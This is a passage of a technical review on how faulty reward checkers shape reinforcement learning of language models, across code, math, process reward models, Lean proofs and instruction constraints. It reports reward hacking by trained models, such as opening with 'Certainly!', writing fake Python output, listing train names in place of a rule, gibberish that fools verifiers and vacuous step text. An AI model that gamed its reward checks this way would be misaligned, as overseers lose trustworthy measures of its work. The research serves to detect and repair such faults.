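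Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also used code, because it gave them an accurate checker that they could corrupt. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, rewarded it by the share of tests passed, and flipped the test results at random. When they flipped all the results for a whole group of responses together, the final score stayed within one percentage point of the clean run for flip rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. It dropped substantially at 40%. The title is stronger than these results justify, as the paper makes clear, since the 95% interval at a 20% flip rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

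Flipping a whole group turns every reward $r$ into $1-r$, so every advantage changes sign and keeps its size. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the clean one, which is again the factor $J$, since both error rates equal $p$. Flipping individual rewards at the same rate gives the same $J$ but did more damage. At 10%, the best validation score was 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.864 with individual ones, against 0.900 without noise. The GRPO formula suggests why. If all four attempts at the kennel problem fail, flipping the whole group turns them into four passes, and the model still learns nothing from it. Flipping only one reward gives a wrong response an advantage of +1.73. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but $J$ evidently does not fully account for the damage, even when the errors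 are random.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that flipped the rewards for 40% of the math questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, although $J$ is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only a delay. Qwen's resilience is hard to interpret because some Qwen models have improved on MATH-500 even with random rewards.

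### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The theory assumes that a checker's errors are unrelated to how a response is written, but real checkers break this assumption. The full stop that causes an error in Math-Verify does so every time, and a model can learn such regularities during training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) called these errors systematic and studied them by building faults into a perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could generate unlimited problems and measure true accuracy. They trained two base models on this task with various faults in the checker. The table shows how often a single response was correct after training, compared with 20.6% for the Qwen model and 16.2% for OLMo before training.

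| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects any response with a certain LaTeX symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
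| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered scores by a few points, except that OLMo lost more than 13 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm, because the models learned to avoid the kinds of responses the checker wrongly rejected. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every response in English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving, while OLMo learned to write responses whose language the detector misidentified.

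Systematic false positives were much worse. With the "Certainly" fault, the model learned to open with "Certainly!" and then solve the problem much as before. Nearly every response soon passed, and since equal rewards give every response an advantage of zero, learning plateaued. With the "python" fault, the model learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by an invented output. Code-like responses received the reward, while careful arithmetic without the word "python" did not always receive it, and the model lost a skill it had at the start.

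The collapse contradicts the simple theory. None of the false positive faults makes the checker reject a correct answer, so $f_-$ is zero and $J = 1 - f_+$ cannot fall below zero. By the "rate, not fate" argument, training might stall but should never reverse. Training reverses because the checker always rewards one particular kind of wrong response, rather than all kinds equally, and the model can produce more of that kind.

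To predict which faults are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$. They take the responses $y$ that contain the trigger and average the advantage $A^*(y)$ that each would have received from a perfect checker:

$$C(t) = \mathrm{mean}\{A^*(y) : y \text{ contains } t\}$$

A positive conditional advantage means that responses containing the trigger are better than average. The training was repeated with 51 three-word triggers. "To the result", a phrase from sound worked solutions, appeared in 12.1% of the base model's responses and had a conditional advantage of 0.27. When it was rewarded, accuracy levelled off at 68%. "Reason step by" was about as frequent, but its conditional advantage was −0.13 because it occurred when the model just repeated the prompt. When it was rewarded, accuracy ended at 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar negative value but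 appeared in only 5.9% of responses. The model stopped using this phrase before it could learn to exploit the reward, and accuracy reached 89%.

A fault therefore does most harm when the model already produces the trigger fairly often and the trigger tends to accompany bad work. The checker's error rate at the start of training does not measure either of these. When Egashira and colleagues changed the checker to accept near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both, it made fewer errors at first, but training ended worse. A fault that harms one model can be harmless to another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the trigger word "python" during training, and its results matched those with a perfect checker.

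These faults were artificial, but Huang, Zeng and colleagues saw one arise naturally. They fine-tuned their small verifier on labelled examples, which improved its precision and recall on the responses that the rules reject, and then used it as a reward. After about 450 training iterations, the verifier's scores surged, while GPT-4o's scores for the same responses diverged and later fell steeply. The model under training had learned that a lone "{" or a long run of gibberish often passed. The verifier without fine-tuning caused no such problem, although it also accepted a meaningless symbol in 23.6% of direct tests. Huang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the model being trained was too weak to find the flaw. A third verifier, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, resisted nearly all the attacks, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

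Rule-based checkers can also be gamed. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models for a logical rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tests whether the rule labels every train correctly, so a response can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a rule. To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and ran the checker again, so that a real rule would still pass but a list of names would fail.

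GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which had been through RLVR, submitted such lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had not, never did. GPT-5-mini submitted none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at the middle setting and 84 at the highest. These models differ in much besides RLVR, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause. A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They trained two identical models, one with the original checker and one with a checker that renames the trains. With the original checker, a gap between the two scores opened midway through training and kept widening, while with the renaming checker it stayed near zero. The original checker works as programmed, but its specification is weaker than the request, as with the instruction checker that accepted bold keywords in place of an answer about the flower shop.

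### Whether training inherits false positives or amplifies them

Some researchers conclude from such results that reinforcement learning creates responses that exploit the checker, while others hold that it only brings out what the base model already did. The best evidence for the second view is an experiment on the errors of a real test suite. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter code model on 250 Python tasks. One version earned its reward by passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing about a hundred additional tests per task instead. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses before collecting the data and repeated the design with two other model families.

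The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. On new tasks, scored by the additional tests, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points, and the analysis ruled out a gap of more than 0.75 points. The share of false positives held steady from the first steps through step 400, and the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. Zhang's audit found real bugs in about half of the rewarded false positives, so training rewarded bad code without making it more common. Zhang limits these findings to small models and short runs.

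A mathematical argument predicts the same outcome. It starts from the RLVR objective, with its penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving the base model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For a single prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A little algebra turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\right]$$

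The last term reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy. It multiplies the base model's probabilities for all responses with the same reward by the same number. Training therefore filters out rejected responses but preserves the relative odds of accepted ones, even when one is correct and another is wrong.

Suppose the base model solves the kennel problem 30% of the time and gives a particular wrong answer 3% of the time, and a faulty checker accepts both. One in eleven accepted responses is then wrong. After training with a weak penalty, that share, which is what "inheritance" refers to, is unchanged. But nearly all responses are now accepted ones, about 91% correct and 9% wrong, so the model gives the wrong answer about three times as often as before.

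The proof describes the best policy when the model can set its probabilities for each prompt freely. Real training takes a limited number of steps, and every step changes parameters that all prompts share. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) designed an experiment small enough to measure the difference exactly. The task is to multiply two digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts, and every response is one of the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99. The model is a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, so they could calculate the probability of every response at every step. In the main experiment, the checker accepts the right product and one wrong string for each prompt. Its false positive rate stays fixed, and only the number of prompts that share the same wrong string varies. At one extreme, each prompt has its own wrong string, and at the other, the checker accepts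 a single string, such as 97, for every prompt.

In the base model, wrong strings made up 12.8% of the accepted probability, averaged over prompts. After training, they made up 2.5% when each prompt had its own wrong string and 16.0% when all prompts shared one. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second. If the filter argument held, sharing the wrong string would have made no difference.

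The cause lies in how GRPO and its relatives compare responses with an average. Suppose a fraction $V$ of responses passes on every prompt, and a fraction $u$ of prompts accepts 97. Where 97 passes, its advantage before scaling is $1-V$, and the update makes it more likely. Where it fails, its advantage is $-V$, and the update makes it less likely. Because the prompts share parameters, each update also affects the others. If the model is equally likely to produce 97 everywhere and the prompts influence one another equally, the total push is proportional to

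$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

A wrong answer gains if it passes on most prompts and loses if it passes on few. Because the pass rate $V$ rises during training, a wrong answer can gain at first and lose later. Li and colleagues caution that their full version of this formula covers only one of several influences of similar size, and that it indicates the direction of the change more than the amount.

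They confirmed the role of shared parameters by giving each prompt its own copy of the network. The number of prompts that shared a wrong string then had no effect. With one wrong string accepted for every prompt, the separate copies reached 95.9% accuracy and produced a smaller share of wrong strings than the base model. Even the separate copies did not act as a pure filter, because gradient steps favour whichever accepted response is already more probable, and for most prompts that was the correct one.

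The evidence that training suppresses rare errors is stronger than the evidence from the 16.0% figure that it amplifies common ones. That figure averages ten runs, which ranged from 2% to 56% and had a median of 11%, below the base model's share. Amplification was clear at three times the learning rate, where the wrong share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. It was just as clear with GRPO. At still higher learning rates, even errors specific to one prompt grew. The experiment shows that training can depart from the filter in either direction, depending partly on the learning rate.

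The number of errors removed is a poor measure of how much a checker repair helps. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that eliminated equally many accepted errors. One removed a wrong string that the checker accepted on every prompt, and the other removed wrong strings specific to single prompts. Accuracy after training was 98.7% with the first and 90.9% with the second, and the gap was 38 points at the higher learning rate. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the base model was no substitute for repairs. It returned the mix of accepted responses to the base model's, as expected from the filter argument, but where training had been suppressing the errors, this cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

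Li and colleagues suggest that the studies may disagree because they examined different errors. The weak tests in Zhang's experiment accepted different wrong programs on different tasks, whereas a trick such as overwriting the test file works on every task. The "python" trigger and listing trains by name also work on every problem. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has yet measured the relevant quantities in a full-sized language model. Zhang also found that the share of false positives stayed stable, while the small model would predict a fall.

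The training reward does not reveal whether the share of accepted responses that are wrong is rising or falling. Suppose the checker accepts 50% of responses and a tenth of those are wrong, so 45% of all responses are correct. If acceptance rises to 80% but half of the accepted responses are now wrong, only 40% are correct, even though the reward has risen. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that training logs cannot reveal these errors either. They compare a world in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are not. The prompts, the checker and the training algorithm are the same in both, so the records of prompts, responses, rewards and gradients follow the same distribution, and no monitor that sees only these records can tell the two apart. Nor can any correction based on them guarantee to reduce the errors without also reducing correct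 responses. That guarantee requires outside information, such as an audit that establishes whether some of the accepted responses are really correct.

The amount of outside information needed depends on the error. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this on one step in ten largely repaired the plateaus. With the "python" fault, it only delayed the collapse, and preventing it took a perfect checker on every second step.

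## Rewarding proofs and reasoning steps

An answer checker can work perfectly and still reward a bad solution. The kennel solution that ignores the bulldogs reaches the correct answer, 147, so it gets the same reward as a sound solution. The flaw matters to a student who wants to learn the method and to anyone who asked for a proof, though it may not matter to a user who only needs the number.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

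Measuring this gap requires reading the solutions. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's Minerva models, reports a hand check of 100 MATH problems, 20 from each difficulty level. About 8% of the correct answers came from incorrect or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level. The share was also about 30% on problems where the most common answer among 256 samples was wrong and only one sample was right. Pass@k therefore overstates how often a model can produce a sound solution, especially on hard problems with many samples.

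*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) compared models specialised in mathematics and found that the share of correct answers with a wrong step in the reasoning fell to about 20% as accuracy rose, then stayed there as accuracy rose further.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model they had trained on final answers alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the reasoning behind the model's correct answers, and its verdicts agreed well with those of human experts (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.90). With 1,024 attempts per problem, the model reached the right answer at least once on 57.9% of AIME 2024 problems, but produced a sound solution on only 26.7%. Part of that gap is luck, since a program guessing whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would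 hit the answer to 64% of AIME problems in 1,024 tries.

Luck does not explain all the correct answers that follow flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues sorted the flaws by hand and found that the most common was an algebraic step taken without checking its conditions, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$. Other solutions went through confused steps and then stated the correct result without deriving it, which they call a miracle step. When they made the model answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 likeliest for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. On AIME, 64 random guesses would include the right answer 6.4% of the time. The likeliest explanation is that the model has memorised some answers from its training data, although Mang and colleagues stress that their evidence is only correlational. If they are right, rewarding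 the final answer reinforces recall as strongly as derivation.

Larger models make the same mistakes. On 32 problems that the small model had solved only through unsound reasoning, the reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Selecting problems this way makes such errors more likely, so these figures are weak evidence of how often they occur on ordinary problems.

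A model is unlikely to produce a correct proof by accident. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), experts graded full proofs by 11 models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, for which AIME is a qualifier. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points and every other model earned less than 5%, although several of them did well on AIME. LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026* lists only one model, MiniMax M3, which earned 36 of 42 points on the 2026 olympiad. The two results are not strictly comparable, because two judge models graded the 2026 proofs against expert-written rubrics, and the lower score counted.

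People still grade research mathematics. The First Proof project paid experts, who spent two days at Harvard assessing AI proofs of research-level problems. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, they counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to patch, and some answers were borderline. One of the organisers called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task". Reinforcement learning needs many thousands of such grades, so researchers have tried to automate the grading.

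### Process reward models

A process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on individual steps, and one of the two sources of these labels is human annotation. For PRM800K, a set of 800,000 labels that Lightman and colleagues released, people marked each step as good, bad or neutral. Human annotation is expensive and prone to mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the PRM800K labels are wrong.

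The other source is the success rate of continuations, which Math-Shepherd made popular. It cuts a solution off after a step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how many continuations reach the known answer. If a solution to a kennel problem begins "the shepherds eat 15 kilograms a day" and six of eight continuations reach 147, the step gets a label of 0.75. Another version labels the step 1 if any continuation succeeds. This needs no human labellers, but it measures how likely the model is to reach the answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. A true statement that leads nowhere gets a low label, and a false one gets a high label if the model tends to recover from it or reach the right answer by luck.

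Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write out the usual training objective for labels that mark the first wrong step. Let $r_t$ be the PRM's probability that step $t$ is correct, given the problem and the solution so far, and let $j$ be the position of the first wrong step. The loss for one solution is

$$L = -\sum_{t<j} \log r_t \; - \; \log(1 - r_j)$$

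If every step is correct, the sum runs over all of them and the last term disappears. Suppose the first step of a solution is right and the second is wrong, and the PRM scores them 0.9 and 0.4. The loss is $-\log(0.9 \times 0.6)$, or about 0.62. If the PRM lowers the second score to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.21. The loss leaves out steps after the first error, because it is unclear what "correct" means for a step that builds on a mistake.

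To rank or reward whole solutions, a system has to turn the step scores into one number. It can take their minimum, their product or the last score, and the choice can decide which solution wins, as three invented solutions show:

| Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, each 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.65** | 0.80 |
| 0.99, 0.20, 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.19 | **0.97** |

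Multiplying the step scores penalises long solutions even when every step looks sound. Taking the minimum avoids this, but a single misjudged step can give a good solution a low score. Using only the last score ignores the doubtful middle step in the bottom row, which makes sense only if each score predicts eventual success, since a prediction made at the end already takes the earlier steps into account. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the last score for a Skywork PRM that estimates the chance of success, and the minimum for a Qwen PRM that checks for the first error.

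ProcessBench, a benchmark of human-labelled solutions, tests whether a model can find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, report scores of 31.5 for Math-Shepherd's PRM, 56.5 for a PRM trained on PRM800K and 75.8 for their own, which also reads the steps after the one it is judging. Reading those later steps reduced how often it misplaced the first error from 37.6% to 15.7% of cases. Without them, it often mistook a detour for an error when later reasoning justified it. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general model from 2024 with no special training for the task, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench.

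### What happens when a model trains on step scores

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO in two separate runs. One run rewarded correct final answers, and the other rewarded the product of the step scores from a 7-billion-parameter PRM. The model trained on final answers scored 71.11% on GSM8K and 39.8% on MATH-500, while the model trained on step scores scored 31.16% and 14.2%.

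With a 7-billion-parameter model, the GSM8K scores were 92.33% and 92.00%, so the damage is not inevitable. The problems may simply have been easy enough for the larger model that its accuracy barely fell, but one pair of runs at each size is too little evidence to explain the difference.

Tiwari and colleagues rewarded the same small Qwen model with PRM scores alone on AIME 2024 problems. With the Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the PRM was rewarding, they had a language model reword the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score on these problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Phrasing therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

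The other 57% came from the PRM overrating something in the content, not from better mathematics, since accuracy remained close to zero. An ordinary robustness test would probably have missed the problem with style. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded existing solutions that no model had optimised, the scores given by a larger Skywork PRM fell by only 0.02 on average.

The Qwen PRM failed in another way. The reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps, but accuracy fell to zero because the model responded to every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so the minimum score over its steps is high. The same PRM had resisted a direct attack in which an optimiser searched for token strings that would raise the scores of bad solutions.

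PRMs that are prompted language models have similar weaknesses. *PAPO* (2026) describes a small case study of a model trained on an LLM judge's assessment of its reasoning. On harder problems, the model's responses became two to three times as long and drifted off topic, though they were still well formatted and looked mathematical.

One remedy is to use the PRM only where the answer checker has nothing to teach, as when every response to a prompt fails. That happened on 45.6% of MATH prompts for Agrawal and colleagues' small model. Their method, VeriGate, keeps the ordinary reward whenever some responses pass and some fail, and turns to the PRM when all of them fail. Even then, it does not reward a solution's total score. If step $k$ of response $i$ has the score $r_{i,k}$ and the response has $S_i$ steps, every token in step $j$ receives the advantage

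$$A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma(c)}, \qquad c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

where $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of $c$ over all steps of all responses to the prompt. A step thus earns credit for the quality of what follows it, compared with the other attempts.

VeriGate scored 72.1% on GSM8K with the small model. Either half of the design alone recovered most of the lost accuracy. The product of step scores reached 71.0% when the PRM was used only on failed prompts, and the relative step scores reached 67.7% when it was used on all prompts. The reported average improvement of about 20% over ordinary GRPO is an average of relative gains, and most of it comes from AMC, where the score rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. GSM8K improved by only one point and MATH-500 by less than two.

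Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same if a trick raises or rescales the scores of all responses to a prompt equally. The proof does not cover a trick that appears in only some responses. For example, if step scores lie between 0 and 1, adding harmless steps to one response increases $c$ for everything before them.

A second PRM not used in training can help detect such exploits. On hard prompts, the model trained on the product received an average score of 0.51 from the PRM used in its training and 0.03 from Math-Shepherd's. VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14 respectively. Both models answered correctly less than 2% of the time, so the closer agreement between the PRMs did not come with more solved problems.

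Gadetsky and colleagues reduced reward hacking by training the PRM without labels. They inserted a plus or minus sign after each step and measured the probability a language model assigned to each pattern of signs. A PRM trained to match these probabilities led to reward hacking less often than one trained on human labels, but did not eliminate it. It also gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 4% higher accuracy than a reward for correct answers did.

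### Grading a whole proof

Human markers grade olympiad proofs with a rubric, which lists what a complete solution must establish and how many points each part is worth. Automated graders can also use rubrics. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one for each training problem, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score solutions against it from 0 to 10. Among solutions with correct answers, the reasoning was flawed in 98.2% of those that scored 0 and 17.6% of those that scored 10.

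They then used this score as the reward instead of the correctness of the final answer. The share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell from 175 cases to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more explicit solutions. Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores for training the grader and judged the final results, so the improvement could partly reflect Gemini's grading biases. A human check found no sign of bias towards the rubric-trained model, but nobody has tested how much of the improvement comes from the rubrics rather than from using a strong teacher.

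*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, applies the idea to problems that ask for a proof. Its grader writes a critique and gives the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor gaps and 0 if it fails. The grader's training reward is $1 - |\hat s - s|$, where $s$ is an expert's score and $\hat s$ is the grader's. With that reward alone, a grader can give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults it lists. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed faults exist, and made the second model's verdict part of the grader's reward.

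The proof-writing model is rewarded with the grader's score, plus a smaller reward for assessing its own proof accurately. Training therefore favours finding and repairing gaps before submitting a proof. With extensive sampling and revision, the model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

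How well such graders match experts depends on the information they are given. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) collected expert marks for 435 AI proofs of competition problems. The best grader was given a reference solution and a marking scheme, and combined several verdicts. Its marks differed from the experts' by an average of 0.93 points out of 7. The study also used graders to choose the best of 16 proofs. The chosen proofs averaged 2.48 points with a right-or-wrong grader, 4.14 with the best grader, and 4.62 with the experts' marks. The best grader therefore achieved most of the possible gain over the right-or-wrong grader despite its average error of almost a point, at least with 16 candidates from models that had not been trained against it.

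Proofs of new theorems have no reference solution to check against. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference solutions rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. The strong model's mistakes were harder to detect. A grader that stays fixed while the model improves may therefore become less reliable during training, even if the model does not deliberately exploit it.

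### Formal proof and what the kernel certifies

A small program called the kernel checks the steps of a proof written in Lean, so the result does not depend on anyone's judgement. The reward is 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 if it does not. Style does not affect the reward, and the kernel rejects a proof with a gap in its argument.

The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, the infinitude of primes can be formalised as the statement that for every natural number $n$ there is a prime $p$ with $p \ge n$. If the translator forgets the condition $p \ge n$, the statement becomes only that a prime exists, which can be proved by giving the number 2 as an example.

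Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such faults in five widely used Lean benchmarks. Several came from Lean's arithmetic, in which every operation must return a value. Division by zero gives zero, and so does 2 − 3 in the natural numbers, so a formula that looks right on paper can be false in Lean. Other statements left out half of the question or a hypothesis, such as the requirement in an algebra exercise that a space be finite-dimensional. One had contradictory hypotheses, from which Lean can prove anything.

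Their automatic checkers raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the benchmarks, which contain about 10,000 problems in all. In 398 cases the fault was formally certified, for example by a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These counts are not error rates, because many versions contain the same problems and half of the certified cases came from a single benchmark that introduced statements as axioms.

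The faults distort scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered the pass rates. When a prover fails, it can be hard to tell whether the statement is faulty or just difficult. For *MathlibLemma* (2026), experts tried to prove by hand a sample of the statements that models had failed to prove. Many were provable, while others were missing boundary conditions that mathematicians take for granted.

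The software around the kernel can also fail. Lean's placeholder `sorry` lets an author leave a proof for later, but it also adds the unproved statement to the known facts, where a prover can cite it. In older versions of Lean, a bug let a search command report success without a kernel-checked proof. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, depended on that bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, and a stricter checking tool now restricts the axioms and commands that a proof may use.

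These weaknesses matter most when a model writes both the statement and the proof. Gupta and Joshi describe a training method that takes the most common answer among a model's samples, translates the claim that it is correct into Lean, and rewards the answer if a prover can prove the translated claim. Over nine benchmarks, one model trained this way averaged 35.40, against 35.56 when it trained on the true answers. But the pipeline's precision was 84.5%, so roughly one accepted answer in six was wrong. If Lean's kernel is sound, these errors probably come from the translation.

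Language models can help to check translations, but people have to review the results. On 92 problems with known faults or corrections, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults that Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked about, but about three in four of its warnings were false alarms. A strong prover can also expose a bad statement by solving it too easily. Harmonic's prover Aristotle resolved a Paul Erdős problem in a weaker form than he had intended, and nobody noticed the mistranslation until the trivial proof appeared. Research increasingly needs such checks too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) used an AI model to compare each Lean statement with the theorem in the published paper.

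Even a one-line formal statement can take care to check. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, contains a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the zeros of the zeta function $\zeta$: if $\zeta(s) = 0$, and $s$ is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of $s$ is 1/2. To trust a Lean proof of it, a mathematician must confirm that the final theorem matches this statement, that Mathlib's $\zeta$ is the function Riemann meant, and that the proof assumes no extra axioms. The mathematician must also understand why 1 is excluded. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires one, so Mathlib assigns a placeholder, and the exclusion keeps the hypothesis from depending on it.

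## Rewarding instructions that a program can check

Unlike Lean's kernel, which checks a whole proof, a word counter checks only one part of the request for a lentil soup recipe. Training on such partial checks makes models much better at meeting constraints, but it can make their answers worse.

### From a request to a reward

To make a training prompt, researchers take an ordinary request and add constraints from a list of templates. Each template has blanks, such as the N in "at most N words", and a short program that reads a response and returns pass or fail. Pyatkin and colleagues generated 60,000 to 100,000 prompts this way for most of their experiments. They used IFEval's 25 templates and 29 new ones, which they call IFTrain, and excluded contradictory combinations.

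If a request carries $n$ constraints, and $v_i(y)$ is 1 when response $y$ passes check $i$ and 0 when it fails, a common reward is the share of checks passed:

$$r_{\mathrm{ver}}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(y)$$

Suppose the soup request has three constraints: at most 100 words, no commas, and the closing phrase "Enjoy your soup." A base model writes four drafts.

| Draft | Length | No commas | Closing phrase | Reward |
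|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130-word recipe with commas | fail | fail | pass | 0.33 |
| 92-word recipe, closing phrase in bold | pass | pass | fail | 0.67 |
| 95-word recipe that meets all three | pass | pass | pass | 1.00 |
| "Enjoy your soup." and nothing else | pass | pass | pass | 1.00 |

The second draft fails only because bold type puts asterisks around the phrase, so the text ends with an asterisk instead of a full stop. The loose scoring of Zhou and colleagues corrects this by also testing the response with the asterisks, the first line and the last line removed, singly and in every combination. A constraint counts as met if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes, so the second draft gets full marks.

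However, different versions of a response can meet different constraints. For example, a recipe without commas might have 102 words, including a one-word title on its first line and "Enjoy your soup." on its last. It meets the word limit only if the last line is removed, but then it lacks the closing phrase. Loose scoring accepts both constraints, although no single version meets both.

Some training runs reward only responses that pass every check. Under GRPO, which compares each response with the average of its group, the second draft gets an advantage of −0.30 when the reward is the share of checks passed, but −1, the same as the first draft, when the reward is all-or-nothing. Responses also pass every check less often as constraints are added. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark run on 14 recent models, an average of 33.5% of the models solved a task with one constraint, 21.7% with two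 and 13.7% with three. With an all-or-nothing reward, more constraints therefore mean more groups in which every response fails, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

The checkers are fairly accurate at what they test for. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) compared 19 of them with human labels, and 18 agreed exactly. The other, which looks for at least two named sources, wrongly rejected three of 15 responses. The samples were small, with 15 to 31 responses per checker. A checker that errs on one response in ten would still have a 21% chance of matching the human labels on all 15.

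Prompts can be faulty too. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found an IFEval prompt that requires at least four "#" characters, but the original checker handled only letters. Another prompt requires the model to repeat a sentence that contains commas while avoiding commas.

The fourth soup draft is a more serious problem because every checker scores it correctly. It meets all three constraints, so training reinforces it exactly as much as the complete recipe.

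### When a constraint conflicts with the request

To illustrate the difference between satisfying a constraint and answering well, Pyatkin and colleagues use a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. An ordinary recipe breaks this rule by repeating words such as "the", "and" and "grams". A model could follow the rule by writing "Whisk yolks with sugar. Fold in mascarpone. Dip ladyfingers into espresso, layer, dust cocoa, chill overnight." But that version gives no quantities, and the single word "Tiramisu" would also pass the check. Many users would probably prefer a full recipe that breaks the rule.

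Many models prioritise the recipe, but models trained on constraint checks tend to prioritise the rule. The ban on repeated words is one of the 29 IFTrain templates. The manual check for conflicts between constraints and the request covered only the test prompts. The filter for training prompts only compares constraints with one another, so a model can encounter conflicts like this one in training.

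An LLM judge that scores response quality usually sees the request without the constraints. If a prompt asks for a recipe with no repeated words, for example, the judge sees only the request for a recipe, and it will mark down even the best recipe that obeys the ban. Following such a constraint therefore lowers the quality score somewhat.

### What models learn from constraint checks alone

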